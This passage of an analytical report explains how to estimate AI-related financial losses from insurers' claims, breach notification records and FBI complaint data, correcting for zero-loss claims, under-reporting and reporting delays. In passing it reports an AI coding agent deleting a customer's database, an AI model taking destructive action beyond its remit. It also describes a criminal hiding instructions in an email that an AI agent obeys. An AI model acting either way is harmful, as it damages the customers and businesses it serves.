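Including or leaving out claims recorded at $0 can change the average claim severalfold. Suppose the furniture maker's insurer has 500 policies and receives ten claims in the first year. It records $600,000 for the furniture maker, $100,000 and $50,000 for two other customers, and $0 for the other seven claims.

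| | All claims | Claims with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 10 | 3 |
| Claims per 100 policies | 2 | 0.6 |
| Average claim | $75,000 | $250,000 |
| Loss per 100 policies | $150,000 | $150,000 |

The average claim more than triples when the insurer excludes zero-loss claims, but the loss per 100 policies stays the same. The loss per policy is therefore safer to use for calibration than the average claim.

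### Why the number of policies matters

The insurer can calculate a loss per policy only because it knows that it sold 500 policies. At Resilience, for example, the number of claims roughly doubled in the year to the first half of 2026, but claims per 100 policies rose by only 36 percent, from 33.7 to 45.9, so the number of policies must have grown by about half. Somebody who had only the claims could not have told how much of the doubling came from new customers. Users of news-based databases have the same problem, because they have only the incidents.

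A policy is still a rough unit of exposure, because it can cover a bakery or a bank. According to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026), Coalition received 1.21 claims per 100 policies in 2025 from companies with under $25 million in revenue, and 5.72 from those with over $100 million. If Coalition replaced ten of every 100 small customers with large ones, its overall frequency would rise by about 0.45 claims per 100 policies, or nearly a third, even if no company became easier to attack. Analysts should therefore compare claim frequencies among companies of similar size.

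The number of policies also doesn't show how many customers use AI. That matters little for fraud, which can hit any company, but only a company with an AI agent can lose money when its agent fails. Kenneally found that insurers collect little information about their customers' AI systems and often rely on general cyber questionnaires. Until insurers ask which customers use AI, dividing claims by policies will give a good estimate of the rate of attacks on customers but a poor estimate of how often customers' own AI fails.

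### Three trends for one year

Coalition's average claim fell by 19 percent in 2025, to $116,000. At-Bay's rose slightly, from $216,000 to a record $221,000. For the insurer Chubb's largest American customers, the average claim doubled from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million, according to Insurance Journal (2026), citing Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026).

| Insurer | Customer's annual revenue | Average claim, 2024 | Average claim, 2025 | Change |
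|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | All | $143,000* | $116,000 | −19% |
| Coalition | Under $25 million | $91,000* | $77,000 | −15% |
| Coalition | Over $100 million | $288,000* | $268,000 | −7% |
| At-Bay | All | $216,000 | $221,000 | +2% |
| At-Bay | Under $25 million | $143,000 | $180,000 | +26% |
| At-Bay | $100 million to $500 million | $459,000 | $314,000 | −32% |
| Chubb, US | Under $100 million | $215,000 | $142,000 | −34% |
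| Chubb, US | $100 million to $999 million | $619,000 | $759,000 | +23% |
| Chubb, US | $1 billion or more | $2.2 million | $4.4 million | +100% |

*Calculated from the 2025 figure and the percentage change.

Much of the difference in average claims comes from the size of the customers. The claims in NetDiligence's study range from under $1,000 to over $500 million, but only eight exceeded $100 million. Companies with at least $2 billion in revenue made only 2 percent of the claims but accounted for 51 percent of the cost. A few bad incidents can therefore sharply raise the average for an insurer of large companies. That average is also likely to be much higher than the average for an insurer of small companies. Willis's average of about $5.3 million for a ransomware incident is around 20 times Coalition's average ransomware claim of $262,000.

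The size labels are also inconsistent. A company with $1.5 billion in revenue is "large" in Chubb's American figures, but NetDiligence would class it as a small or medium enterprise. In Chubb's European figures, that category includes only companies with at most $10 million in revenue.

Some published loss figures don't come from insurance claims. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body funded by insurers, puts the median annual loss from a security breach at nearly $3 million, more than 13 times At-Bay's average claim. In data with a few huge losses, the median is normally well below the average, so the two figures must cover very different sets of events. The Geneva Association's figure may cover mainly incidents serious enough for a loss figure to become public.

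The average claim from Chubb's largest American customers doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the number of claims fell from about 15 per 100 policies to 10. Multiplying the number of claims by the average claim gives a rise of a third, from $33 million per 100 policies to $44 million. Chubb attributes the larger claims partly to business interruption and to lawsuits over data breaches and privacy. It also reports that it has offered lower coverage limits since 2021, so the underlying losses may have grown faster than the claims.

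Customer size doesn't fully explain the difference between At-Bay's and Coalition's claims. For companies with under $25 million in revenue, At-Bay's average claim rose by 26 percent while Coalition's fell by 15 percent, and At-Bay's was more than twice as large. One reason may be that At-Bay was unlucky with a single ransomware group, Akira, which attacked companies through one brand of network device and was behind more than 40 percent of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025. At-Bay's average ransomware claim for these small companies rose by 40 percent. But Coalition's customers also suffered many attacks through that brand, and Coalition's average ransomware claim fell.

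The average cost of a claim also depends on the mix of claims. Business email compromise, in which a criminal gets into an email account, cost Coalition an average of $27,000 and became 15 percent more common. Fraudulent transfers cost an average of $141,000 and became 18 percent less common. Based on the published changes, this shift would have lowered Coalition's average by about 7 percent even if no type of claim had become cheaper.

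Timing may account for much of the rest. At-Bay publishes its actuaries' estimate of what each year's claims will eventually cost, including lawsuits not yet filed. Coalition doesn't say in its summary whether it does the same. It released its report on 6 March 2026, according to Insurance Times' *The data suggests a turning point in the economics of ransomware* (2026), so claims from December were only about three months old. Suppose an insurer makes no such estimate, and each year's claims have reached 81 percent of their final cost when it first reports them, while the previous year's are complete. It would report a 19 percent fall every year, even if final costs stayed the same.

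At-Bay's own figures suggest that including estimated future costs can make a large difference. It reports that one in three ransomware claims involved business interruption and that these averaged $510,000, while the others averaged $168,000. The average across all ransomware claims should then be about $282,000, but At-Bay's headline figure is $508,000, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the headline figure includes estimated future costs and the breakdown doesn't, most of the gap between At-Bay and Coalition on ransomware could be due to a difference in method.

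Depending on which of these insurers an analyst picked, the calibrated damage function could therefore rise steeply, stay flat or fall. For small companies alone, the change in a single year ranges from −34 to +26 percent. AI would have to change losses by more than that for the effect to be visible in one insurer's yearly average. Combining insurers' data would help, provided they first agreed on size bands, which claims to count and how to estimate future costs.

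### Social engineering losses at Resilience

Resilience publishes enough detail to calculate losses per policy for one type of attack. Its headline finding is that social engineering, which means tricking people instead of breaking into systems, rose from 17.7 percent of incurred losses in the first half of 2024 to 85.3 percent in the first half of 2026. AI can make social engineering worse by writing persuasive messages and cloning voices, but the larger share does not by itself show that losses from social engineering rose nearly fivefold.

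To get from a share to dollars, the analyst multiplies four published figures. For the first half of 2024:

> 49.6 claims per 100 policies × 6.3% with a loss × $846,000 average loss × 17.7% from social engineering = about $468,000 per 100 policies

The same calculation for the first half of 2026 gives $626,000, a rise of about a third.

| | First half 2024 | Second half 2024 | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First half 2026 |
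|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per 100 policies | 49.6 | 38.6 | 33.7 | 40.5 | 45.9 |
| Share with a loss | 6.3% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| Average loss on those claims | $846,000 | $907,000 | $784,000 | $477,000 | $470,000 |
| All losses per 100 policies | $2.64 million | $2.52 million | $1.93 million | $1.22 million | $0.73 million |
| Social engineering's share | 17.7% | 41.3% | 46.9% | 75.2% | 85.3% |
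| Social engineering losses per 100 policies | $468,000 | $1.04 million | $905,000 | $915,000 | $626,000 |

Social engineering's share of losses rose so much because other losses fell from about $2.18 million to $108,000 per 100 policies. If social engineering losses had stayed at $468,000, their share would still have reached 81 percent. In early 2024, 81.5 percent of losses came from incidents at suppliers. Criminals attacked Change Healthcare and CDK Global, whose systems many other businesses depended on, and Resilience saw nothing comparable in early 2026.

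Even the rise of a third depends on the starting point. Social engineering losses more than doubled between the first and second halves of 2024, stayed near $900,000 through 2025, then fell in 2026. Measured from the second half of 2024, they fell by 40 percent. Only one or two claims per 100 policies led to a loss in the latest period, so a few large claims could account for much of the change.

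The category is also broader than fraud. Resilience separately classifies the same losses by what the attackers did, and extortion makes up 73 percent of the total for early 2026. At least 58 percent of all losses must therefore involve both social engineering and extortion, such as an attack that begins with a fake email and ends with a ransom demand. AI could make the email more convincing without changing the size of the ransom, which would raise the chance of success in the four-factor equation but not the loss per success.

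The latest figures are also immature. Resilience publishes them as of the date it compiled the report, and warns that severity will rise as the claims develop. The 3.4 percent share of claims with a loss will probably rise too, since some new claims have not had time to produce one. If social engineering losses from early 2026 grow by two-thirds, they will match the peak of late 2024. Their share of total losses could still fall, because losses from lawsuits take longer to appear than stolen money or a ransom. An analyst should leave the newest half-years out of a calibration, or adjust them based on how the same insurer's older claims grew.

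### How AI losses can drop out of cyber claims

Resilience saw no losses that it could attribute to AI, but many such losses would not appear in cyber claims, because they can fall under another kind of policy or under none.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They describe how the same technology can lead to claims under different policies. An invented legal citation may fall under a lawyer's professional liability policy. A fake video of an executive may lead to a claim for response costs under a cyber policy, while the stolen money falls under a crime policy. Chubb likewise warns that one AI incident can trigger several policies at once. Adding up claims across policies would then count such an incident more than once, while looking only at cyber claims would miss part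 of its cost.

Cyber policies mostly cover losses from security failures, but AI systems can do damage without one, as when an AI coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a customer's database in 2025. Kenneally found that insurance rarely covers actions an AI system takes by itself unless there is a clear link to a security failure. According to Risk & Insurance, Willis found that standard cyber policies are also less likely to cover income lost to an AI system's false answers, or the cost of retraining a compromised model. A fault that makes a robot crash into a wall fits better under property or general liability insurance, but Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) warns that new exclusions for machine learning routinely rule out such losses in those policies too.

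Insurers can also record AI losses under other categories in their cyber claims data. Some of the lawsuits in Coalition's data accuse chatbot providers of intercepting customers' conversations without consent, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. These count as wrongful data collection, alongside suits over ordinary tracking software. The American Academy of Actuaries points out that recording a new type of attack may require difficult and expensive changes to old claims systems. An insurer may therefore keep using its old categories long after the attacks have changed.

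AI exclusions so far affect other insurance policies more than cyber policies, which Willis found don't typically exclude AI. Leung and colleagues report that Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has standard wording that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional errors, which Leung and colleagues judged would exclude 39 of the 55 threats they considered. They worked from public documents instead of signed contracts, and several insurers have said they don't currently plan to use the exclusions they filed, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

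Exclusions in other types of policy can still change the cyber figures, because a company that can't claim on one policy will try another. Suppose AI causes 100 losses a year, of which 30 lead to cyber claims, 50 to liability claims and 20 to no claim. Liability insurers then exclude AI. Twenty of the 50 liability claims move to cyber policies, and the companies behind the other 30 bear those losses themselves. Cyber claims involving AI rise from 30 to 50 and total insured AI losses fall from 80 to 50, even though AI still causes the same 100 losses.

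Insurers are quickly changing their policy wording on AI. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that they are narrowing AI cover separately in each type of policy, which can leave some losses that no policy covers. The insurer Coalition announced in December 2026 that it believes most AI risk belongs in cyber policies and in technology errors-and-omissions policies, which cover faulty technology products and services. If other insurers agree, cyber claims could rise simply because the policies cover more.

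An analyst can guard against this by noting when each insurer changed its policy wording and not attributing a jump at that date to AI capability. Claims under crime, professional and general liability policies would help show whether losses had moved, as would claims that insurers reject. To deny a claim under an AI exclusion, an insurer has to establish that AI was involved, which it seldom needs to do before paying a cyber claim.

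## Correcting public breach records for missing and late reports

Public breach records include companies that never bought insurance, so they can fill some of the gaps in insurers' claims data. Most of these records exist because a law requires companies to report certain breaches. A new law can therefore raise the count, and the count can appear to fall because companies haven't yet reported their latest breaches. An analyst can correct for both problems only with a rough estimate of how many breaches go unreported.

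### What the breach datasets contain

Researchers have mostly relied on three datasets. The first is the Data Breach Chronology, which the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC) has run since 2005. According to PRC's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), it now contains more than 85,000 notifications. Most of the data in its older archive comes from state attorneys general and the federal health department, as Avanzi, Tan and colleagues explain in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023). The other two are commercial. Advisen's Cyber Loss Data combines news reports with official notices, and SAS OpRisk Global Data covers operational losses and also draws on the media. Avanzi and colleagues point out that the exact collection standards of all three are unknown. A rise in a dataset's count could reflect more breaches, a new reporting law, more press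 attention or an additional source.

None of the 13 states whose files Avanzi and colleagues describe in detail publishes the cost of a breach, and even the number of people affected is often missing. In *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017) used a list from the Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), another non-profit. The list gave the number of people affected for 55 percent of breaches in 2014 and 2015. The notification letters they collected from four states gave it in 39 percent of cases. An analyst who needs dollar figures has to use the commercial datasets. Many or even most records in those datasets lack some fields, so the analyst should first check how many include a loss.

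The datasets also count breaches differently. In 2017 attackers breached a hotel booking system that the travel company Sabre ran and many other businesses used. PRC's older archive records this as one event, while the states' files list Sabre and each affected client separately. The states' method suits a damage function whose exposure is the number of firms, since every client can suffer its own loss, but the count will rise if more firms start to share suppliers. Annual totals also differ between datasets. For 2014, PRC listed 330 breaches and the ITRC listed 783.

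### How notification laws raise the count

All 50 American states passed breach notification laws between 2003 and 2018. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) found no systemic evidence that these laws reduced breaches. But such laws can greatly increase the number of breaches that become known. When Australia made reporting mandatory, notifications rose by 712 percent from the previous year, when reporting was voluntary. If the true number of breaches stayed the same, companies had previously reported at most one in eight.

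Smaller differences between laws also affect how many breaches are reported. Bisogni and colleagues compared the number of reported breaches per firm across states and sectors. States whose attorney general published the notices had 43 percent more reported breaches, other things being equal. A duty to inform credit agencies increased the number by 34 percent, and an exemption for breaches that the company considers unlikely to cause harm reduced it by 21 percent. They estimated that if every state had adopted the first two rules and dropped the exemption, the public would have learned of 1,264 breaches in 2015 instead of 781, a 62 percent increase with the same number of attacks.

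These estimates assume that firms in the same sector face the same risk of a breach in every state. They are also imprecise, since the effect of publication could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent. But they show that an analyst shouldn't add up the states' counts and treat the total as a trend.

Avanzi and colleagues tried to keep the reporting probability steady by analysing eight states separately, leaving out breaches from before each state's reporting duty began, and comparing only breaches of similar size. Size matters because Indiana requires companies to report every breach, while Washington requires reports only for breaches affecting more than 500 residents. Only 7 percent of the breaches in Indiana's file are that large, compared with 90 percent in Washington's.

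After also correcting for late reports, they found that the number of breaches was fairly stable before 2020 and higher afterwards. Their data ends in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so the baseline for an AI damage function was probably rising before generative AI could have contributed much.

Some breaches remain missing from the public files whatever correction method is used. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, 36 states require companies to notify a state agency, but only 21 publish the notices in searchable form. Most states exempt financial institutions that comply with federal rules, and the federal bank regulators don't publish the notices they receive. An analyst studying AI-assisted attacks on banks would therefore have a particularly incomplete record.

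### Why Britain's two counts differ

Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report incidents that significantly disrupt those services. In *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) counted these reports by sending freedom-of-information requests to each regulator. They found 103 reports for 2024, of which 30 concerned cybersecurity. The government's National Cyber Security Centre counted 89 serious incidents in its own reporting year.

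Ali and Hicks conclude that the regulations may miss around two-thirds of serious incidents, but they acknowledge that the NCSC's count and the regulators' count differ in scope. The NCSC's year ran from September 2023 to August 2024, while the regulators' figures cover calendar 2024. The NCSC also deals with government bodies and large companies outside the regulations, and it doesn't depend on mandatory reports to learn of an attack. The tests of seriousness also differ. A spy's theft of files without disruption to a service might count for the NCSC but not for most of the regulators.

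Five of the reports from Scottish health boards also stem from one breach at a supplier, SMS-Teknik, so the 30 reports describe at most 26 separate incidents. Another eight came from Northern Ireland, whose government said that none resulted from a direct cyberattack on the organisation concerned. Some of the 30 may not be among the NCSC's 89.

Estimating the reporting probability therefore takes more than dividing 30 by 89, which gives 34 percent. Someone would have to identify which of the 89 incidents the law required victims to report, then look for those incidents in the regulators' files. If 40 qualified and the regulators had received reports of 20, the probability would be 50 percent. Outside researchers can't do this matching because the NCSC is exempt from freedom-of-information law.

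A new law may also soon increase the number of reports, even if attacks stay constant. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend the reporting duty to data centres and managed service providers. It would also broaden the definition of an incident to include events that could have done harm but didn't.

### Where the 3 percent estimate comes from

Ali and Hicks also cite an estimate that only about 3 percent of cyber incidents become public. It comes from *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents*, in which Sangari, Dallal and Whitman (2022) compared claims on more than 30,000 American cyber policies with over 100,000 public incidents from Advisen's data. For each company size, they divided the frequency of claims by the frequency of public incidents. A ratio of 100 means that insurers received 100 claims for every public incident expected in a similar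 group of companies.

The ratio was around 100 for the smallest companies and close to one for the largest. Sangari and colleagues used these ratios to scale up the public incidents at each company size, and found that public incidents made up about 3 percent of the resulting total. (The paper describes scaling by the reciprocal of the ratio, but as it defines the ratio, the public count has to be multiplied by it.)

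The estimate has errors in both directions. It uses insurers' claims as a complete record of incidents, but companies may not claim for losses below their retention and can't claim for breaches they never notice. Counting those incidents would push the public share below 3 percent. But the list of companies used for the public data included far more businesses with fewer than 15 employees than the US census does. This makes public incidents at small companies look rarer than they are, so the true share could be higher.

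The printed formulas also divide claims by policy-years but divide public incidents, which span decades, only by the number of companies. If the calculation didn't convert the incident count to a yearly rate, the true share would be well below 3 percent.

Even if the figure is right, it is a share of incidents, not of losses. Here is an invented example:

| | Small companies | Large companies | Total |
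|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |
| Loss per incident | $50,000 | $5 million | |
| Reporting probability | 1% | 90% | |
| Public incidents | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| All losses | $50 million | $100 million | $150 million |
| Public losses | $0.5 million | $90 million | $90.5 million |

Only 3 percent of the incidents are public, but they account for 60 percent of the losses. An analyst who estimated total losses by dividing the public losses by 3 percent would get about $3 billion, 20 times the true total.

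The 3 percent figure also comes from American cyber incidents up to 2022, not AI incidents. The differences between companies and types of attack are more useful than the average. Sangari and colleagues estimated that, at companies of the same size, ransomware was about seven times as under-reported as hacking. They suggest this is because companies often have to report stolen data but had no such requirement for ransomware.

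### Correcting for events that nobody reports

The basic correction uses one equation:

> recorded frequency = true frequency × reporting probability

If a record shows 30 breaches a year per 1,000 firms and the reporting probability is 25 percent, the true frequency is 30 ÷ 0.25 = 120. If the analyst knows only that the probability is between 15 and 50 percent, the true frequency could be anywhere from 60 to 200. A calibration should use that whole range instead of a single value.

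Using the same reporting probability for every breach is not enough if larger losses are more likely to become public, as the comparison of American states suggests. In states where companies had to inform neither the attorney general nor credit agencies, the median reported breach affected 2,929 records, more than in states with the strongest publicity rules. Bisogni and colleagues explain that a breach affecting more people has more chances of reaching the press.

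In that case the analyst should weight each recorded event by one divided by its own reporting probability. Suppose small losses have a 10 percent chance of becoming public and large ones a 50 percent chance:

| | Small losses | Large losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per event | $100,000 | $1 million | |
| Recorded events | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 50% | |
| Weight per event | 10 | 2 | |
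| Corrected events | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| Corrected losses | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |

The average recorded loss is $400,000, but the corrected average is about $182,000. An analyst who corrected only the number of events would multiply 220 by $400,000 and get $88 million, more than double the correct total.

The result depends most on the probabilities that are hardest to estimate. If small losses have a 5 percent chance of becoming public instead of 10 percent, corrected losses rise from $40 million to $60 million. Weighting also can't recover a kind of loss that never becomes public, because the records contain no events of that kind to weight.

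### Correcting for late reports

Some breaches are missing from a record only because they have not been reported yet. The hotel chain Marriott suffered a major breach in 2014 but reported it in 2018. Records therefore show too few breaches in the latest periods, much as insurers' records understate the cost of recent claims before lawsuits and settlements arrive.

Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, divide the number of events reported so far by the share that companies normally report by that age. An analyst can estimate these shares from a run-off triangle, a table that groups breaches by when they happened and how long the report took. In this example, all reports arrive within 18 months:

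| When the breaches happened | Reported in months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Total so far | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest half-year | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Middle half-year | 55 | 33 | Not yet known | 88 | 110 |
| Newest half-year | 60 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 60 | 120 |

In the oldest half-year, companies had reported 50 percent of breaches after six months and 80 percent after a year. The corrected totals for the two later half-years are therefore 88 ÷ 0.8 = 110 and 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120. From the oldest half-year to the newest, the reported counts fall by 40 percent, but the corrected totals rise by 20 percent. Avanzi and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. Reported breaches seemed to decline after 2020, but the corrected numbers rose.

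Calculating the shares by pooling all the reports received so far makes delays look shorter than they are, because the newest breaches can appear only if the company reported them quickly. In the table, 165 of the 248 reports, or 67 percent, arrived within six months, although the true share is 50 percent. Sangari and Dallal's method corrects for this bias by using older breaches to estimate the longer delays.

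Reporting delays can also change over time. Companies took two quarters to report 65 percent of the larger Californian breaches from early 2012, but three quarters to report the same percentage of those from late 2021. If the share reported within six months has dropped from 50 to 40 percent, the newest half-year in the table had 150 breaches, not 120.

California has since set a 30-day deadline for notifying consumers. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, only about 10 percent of the state's notifications from 2020 to 2025 would have met it. If faster reporting raised the share of breaches reported within six months to 75 percent, the newest half-year would have had 80 breaches, and an analyst using the old share would overestimate that number by half. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) found that delays also differ by industry. A change in the mix of victims could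 therefore have a similar effect.

Sangari and Dallal tested their correction by predicting how many incidents would be on record a year later. Their predictions from the end of 2017 were too low for the most recent months, while those from the end of 2018 were mostly too high. Even corrected counts are therefore uncertain for the newest months.

This adjustment estimates how many breaches companies will eventually report. To include those they never report, the analyst also has to divide by the chance that a breach is ever reported. If that chance is 25 percent, the newest half-year had 60 ÷ (0.5 × 0.25) = 480 breaches.

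A run-off triangle is harder to build for AI incident databases because it requires the date of the harm. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for fewer than half of the incidents they merged.

### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Two overlapping lists can provide an estimate of the total without a known reporting probability:

> estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap

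Suppose a state's file contains 60 breaches, an insurer's file on the same companies contains 40, and 12 appear in both. The insurer's file includes 12 of the state's 60 breaches, or 20 percent. If it also includes 20 percent of all breaches at those companies, the total is 40 divided by 0.20, or 200. The two files together contain 88 different breaches, so an estimated 112 are in neither file.

This works only if being on one list doesn't make a breach more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases don't meet this condition because they draw largely on the same news. For example, suppose 50 of 200 AI incidents make the news, and two databases each find 30 of those 50, with 18 incidents appearing in both. The formula gives 30 × 30 ÷ 18 = 50, which is the number of incidents in the news. It misses the other 150 because they had no chance of appearing in either database. Adding a third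 database that relies on the news wouldn't help. PRC and Advisen have a similar problem because both use notices from state governments.

An insurer's claims and a state's notices are a better pair, since companies file them for different reasons. But a large breach is still more likely than a small one to be on both lists. The analyst can reduce this problem by making a separate estimate for each size:

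| | Large breaches | Small breaches | Both sizes pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| First list | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Second list | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Overlap | 64 | 9 | 73 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 900 | 396 |

The separate estimates add up to the correct total of 1,000, while the pooled estimate is less than half that. The formula underestimates the total when the lists tend to catch the same events, so its result can still serve as a minimum.

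Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the analyst overlooked three of the 12 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 200 to 267. Sangari and Dallal treated two entries as the same event if they involved the same company and were dated within a week of each other. That rule would miss many matches in AI databases, where the recorded date is often months after the harm began.

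### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who can't defend any of these assumptions can still calculate the highest and lowest values consistent with the record. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends calculating these bounds, a method developed by the economist Charles Manski, for the AI Incident Database.

Suppose a database contains 80 incidents, 20 of which caused serious harm, and the analyst believes that another 20 incidents went unreported. The recorded share of serious incidents is 25 percent. Anywhere from none to all of the missing 20 could have been serious, so the true share is between 20 and 40 percent of all 100 incidents. If 80 incidents went unreported instead, the true share could be anywhere from 12.5 to 62.5 percent.

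With bounds this wide, even a large change in the recorded share may not show whether the true share rose or fell. If the recorded share rose to 35 percent the next year, and half of all incidents still went unreported, the new bounds would be 17.5 to 67.5 percent. These bounds overlap almost completely with the previous year's, so the true share could have fallen.

If we assume that unreported incidents are no more likely to be serious than reported ones, the first year's upper bound drops from 62.5 to 25 percent. The breach data gives this assumption some support, since larger breaches are more likely to become public. It would be harder to defend for AI failures that a company has a strong reason to conceal.

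Bounding financial losses also requires assuming a maximum loss per incident, because losses have no natural upper limit, unlike shares, which can't exceed 100 percent. If 80 incidents are missing and each cost at most $10 million, they add between $0 and $800 million to total losses.

### When reporting errors cancel out

For some purposes the analyst doesn't need to know the reporting probability at all. The recorded change between two periods is:

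> recorded change = true change × change in reporting probability

If the reporting probability is the same in both periods, the last term is one and the recorded trend is correct. Suppose the true number of incidents rises from 1,000 to 1,500:

| Reporting probability | Recorded, first year | Recorded, second year | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in both years | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| 40% in both years | 400 | 600 | +50% |
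| Rises from 10% to 20% | 100 | 300 | +200% |
| Falls from 10% to 5% | 100 | 75 | −25% |

The same applies to a damage function. In the earlier example with two levels of capability, the expected loss per firm was $2,000 at level 1 and $6,000 at level 2. If the record captures 10 percent of losses at both levels, it shows $200 and $600. The starting loss is far too low, but the multiple of three is correct. If the record captures 10 percent at level 1 and 20 percent at level 2, it shows $200 and $1,200, and the analyst would conclude that losses grow sixfold.

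This second error is a serious risk for AI because capability and public attention have risen together. If, for example, the probability that an incident is reported grew by 20 percent a year between 2022 and 2024, then the 50 percent yearly growth in AI Incident Database reports means that actual incidents grew by only 25 percent a year.

The overall reporting probability can also change when the mix of incident types changes, even if the probability for each type stays the same. Suppose companies report 35 percent of hacking incidents and 5 percent of ransomware incidents, in line with the sevenfold difference that Sangari and colleagues estimated. In the first year there are 800 hacking incidents and 200 ransomware incidents, so the record contains 290. The next year there are 500 of each, so the record contains 200. Recorded incidents fall by 31 percent, although the actual total is still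 1,000. Estimating a separate trend for each type avoids this error if the record contains enough incidents of each type.

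## Deciding which losses AI caused

Even a complete record of losses wouldn't show which ones AI caused. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 complaints of online crime that year referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. The insurer Resilience reports no losses that it can attribute to AI. The two disagree less than they seem to because they count different things as AI losses, and neither counts what is needed to calibrate a damage function for misuse.

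### Four meanings of an AI loss

Suppose a company wrongly pays out $50,000. People might call this an AI loss for any of four reasons:

| Meaning | Example | What the analyst has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| AI failure | The company's AI agent misreads a genuine invoice and overpays | What the AI system did |
| Attack on AI | A criminal hides instructions in an email, and the company's AI agent obeys them | How the criminal manipulated the system |
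| Attack using AI | A criminal clones the boss's voice and tells a clerk to pay | Which tools the criminal used |
| Loss caused by AI | The clerk pays because of the cloned voice, and would have ignored an ordinary fake email | What would have happened without AI |

AI causes some, but not all, of the losses from attacks that use it. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to persuade a clerk to make a payment, the fraud is an attack using AI. But if the clerk would also have paid after an ordinary fake email, AI didn't cause the loss.

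A damage function for misuse should estimate the losses that AI adds, so it needs data on losses caused by AI. Existing records mostly cover the other three meanings, because journalists and claims handlers can describe what happened but can't observe what would have happened without AI.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, explains that a treatment has an effect on a patient if the outcome would have been different under another treatment at the same moment. Nobody can observe both outcomes in one patient, so researchers usually estimate an average effect by comparing groups.

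The estimated effect of AI on losses depends on what today's AI is compared with. Suppose fraud costs a group of firms $100,000 a year when criminals use today's AI, $80,000 with last year's AI and $50,000 with none. Today's AI adds $50,000 compared with no AI, but only $20,000 compared with last year's. A damage function needs the comparison with no AI, so the figure to use is $50,000.

The analyst also has to decide what criminals would do without AI. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting scams, in which scammers befriend people online for weeks and then push them into fake cryptocurrency investments. Criminal gangs run these scams largely with trafficked workers. The insiders said these workers were still cheaper than fully automating the scams with AI. Without chatbots, the gangs would presumably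 carry on with workers, scripts and ordinary translation software, and many victims would still lose their money.

### What the FBI's AI label measures

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with total losses of $20.877 billion. Those with an AI label made up 2.2 percent of complaints and 4.3 percent of losses. This was the label's first year, so the data don't yet show a trend.

The FBI defines the AI label as meaning that a complaint refers to AI. Victims write the complaints, and FBI analysts review them and add details such as the type of crime. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that analysts added the label only when the victim had mentioned AI. The label therefore depends mainly on what victims noticed and chose to write down.

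Many victims don't notice that a scammer used AI, because they see only a well-written message. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Yet only 2.7 percent of the FBI's romance scam complaints and 6.0 percent of its investment fraud complaints carry the AI label. The insiders came from scam compounds in Southeast Asia and weren't a random sample of scammers, but the gap is very large. The FBI also concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

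The label can also be applied to losses that AI didn't cause. A fake investment scheme may advertise an "AI trading bot" that doesn't exist. A victim may mistake a real voice for a clone, or mention having asked a chatbot for advice. In the copyright and counterfeiting category, 63 complaints with the AI label account for $10.1 million, or 38 percent of all losses. Some of these may come from people who accuse an AI company of copying their work, rather than from victims of criminals who used AI to commit fraud.

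SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes the $893 million as a floor. That may be true of losses that involved AI, if few were wrongly labeled as such. But the losses that AI caused could be lower, because some of these victims would have lost their money without it.

The average loss is about $40,000 for complaints with the AI label and $20,000 for the rest. This might suggest that AI doubles the cost of a fraud, but most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes:

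| Average loss | AI label | No AI label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $145,000 | $117,000 | +24% |
| All other complaints | $14,500 | $13,000 | +11% |
| All complaints | $39,900 | $20,300 | +97% |

Investment fraud, which costs victims much more than most other crimes, makes up 19 percent of the complaints with the label but 7 percent of those without it. Even the smaller differences may not be due to AI, because people who have lost more money may write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

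### Correcting for wrong labels

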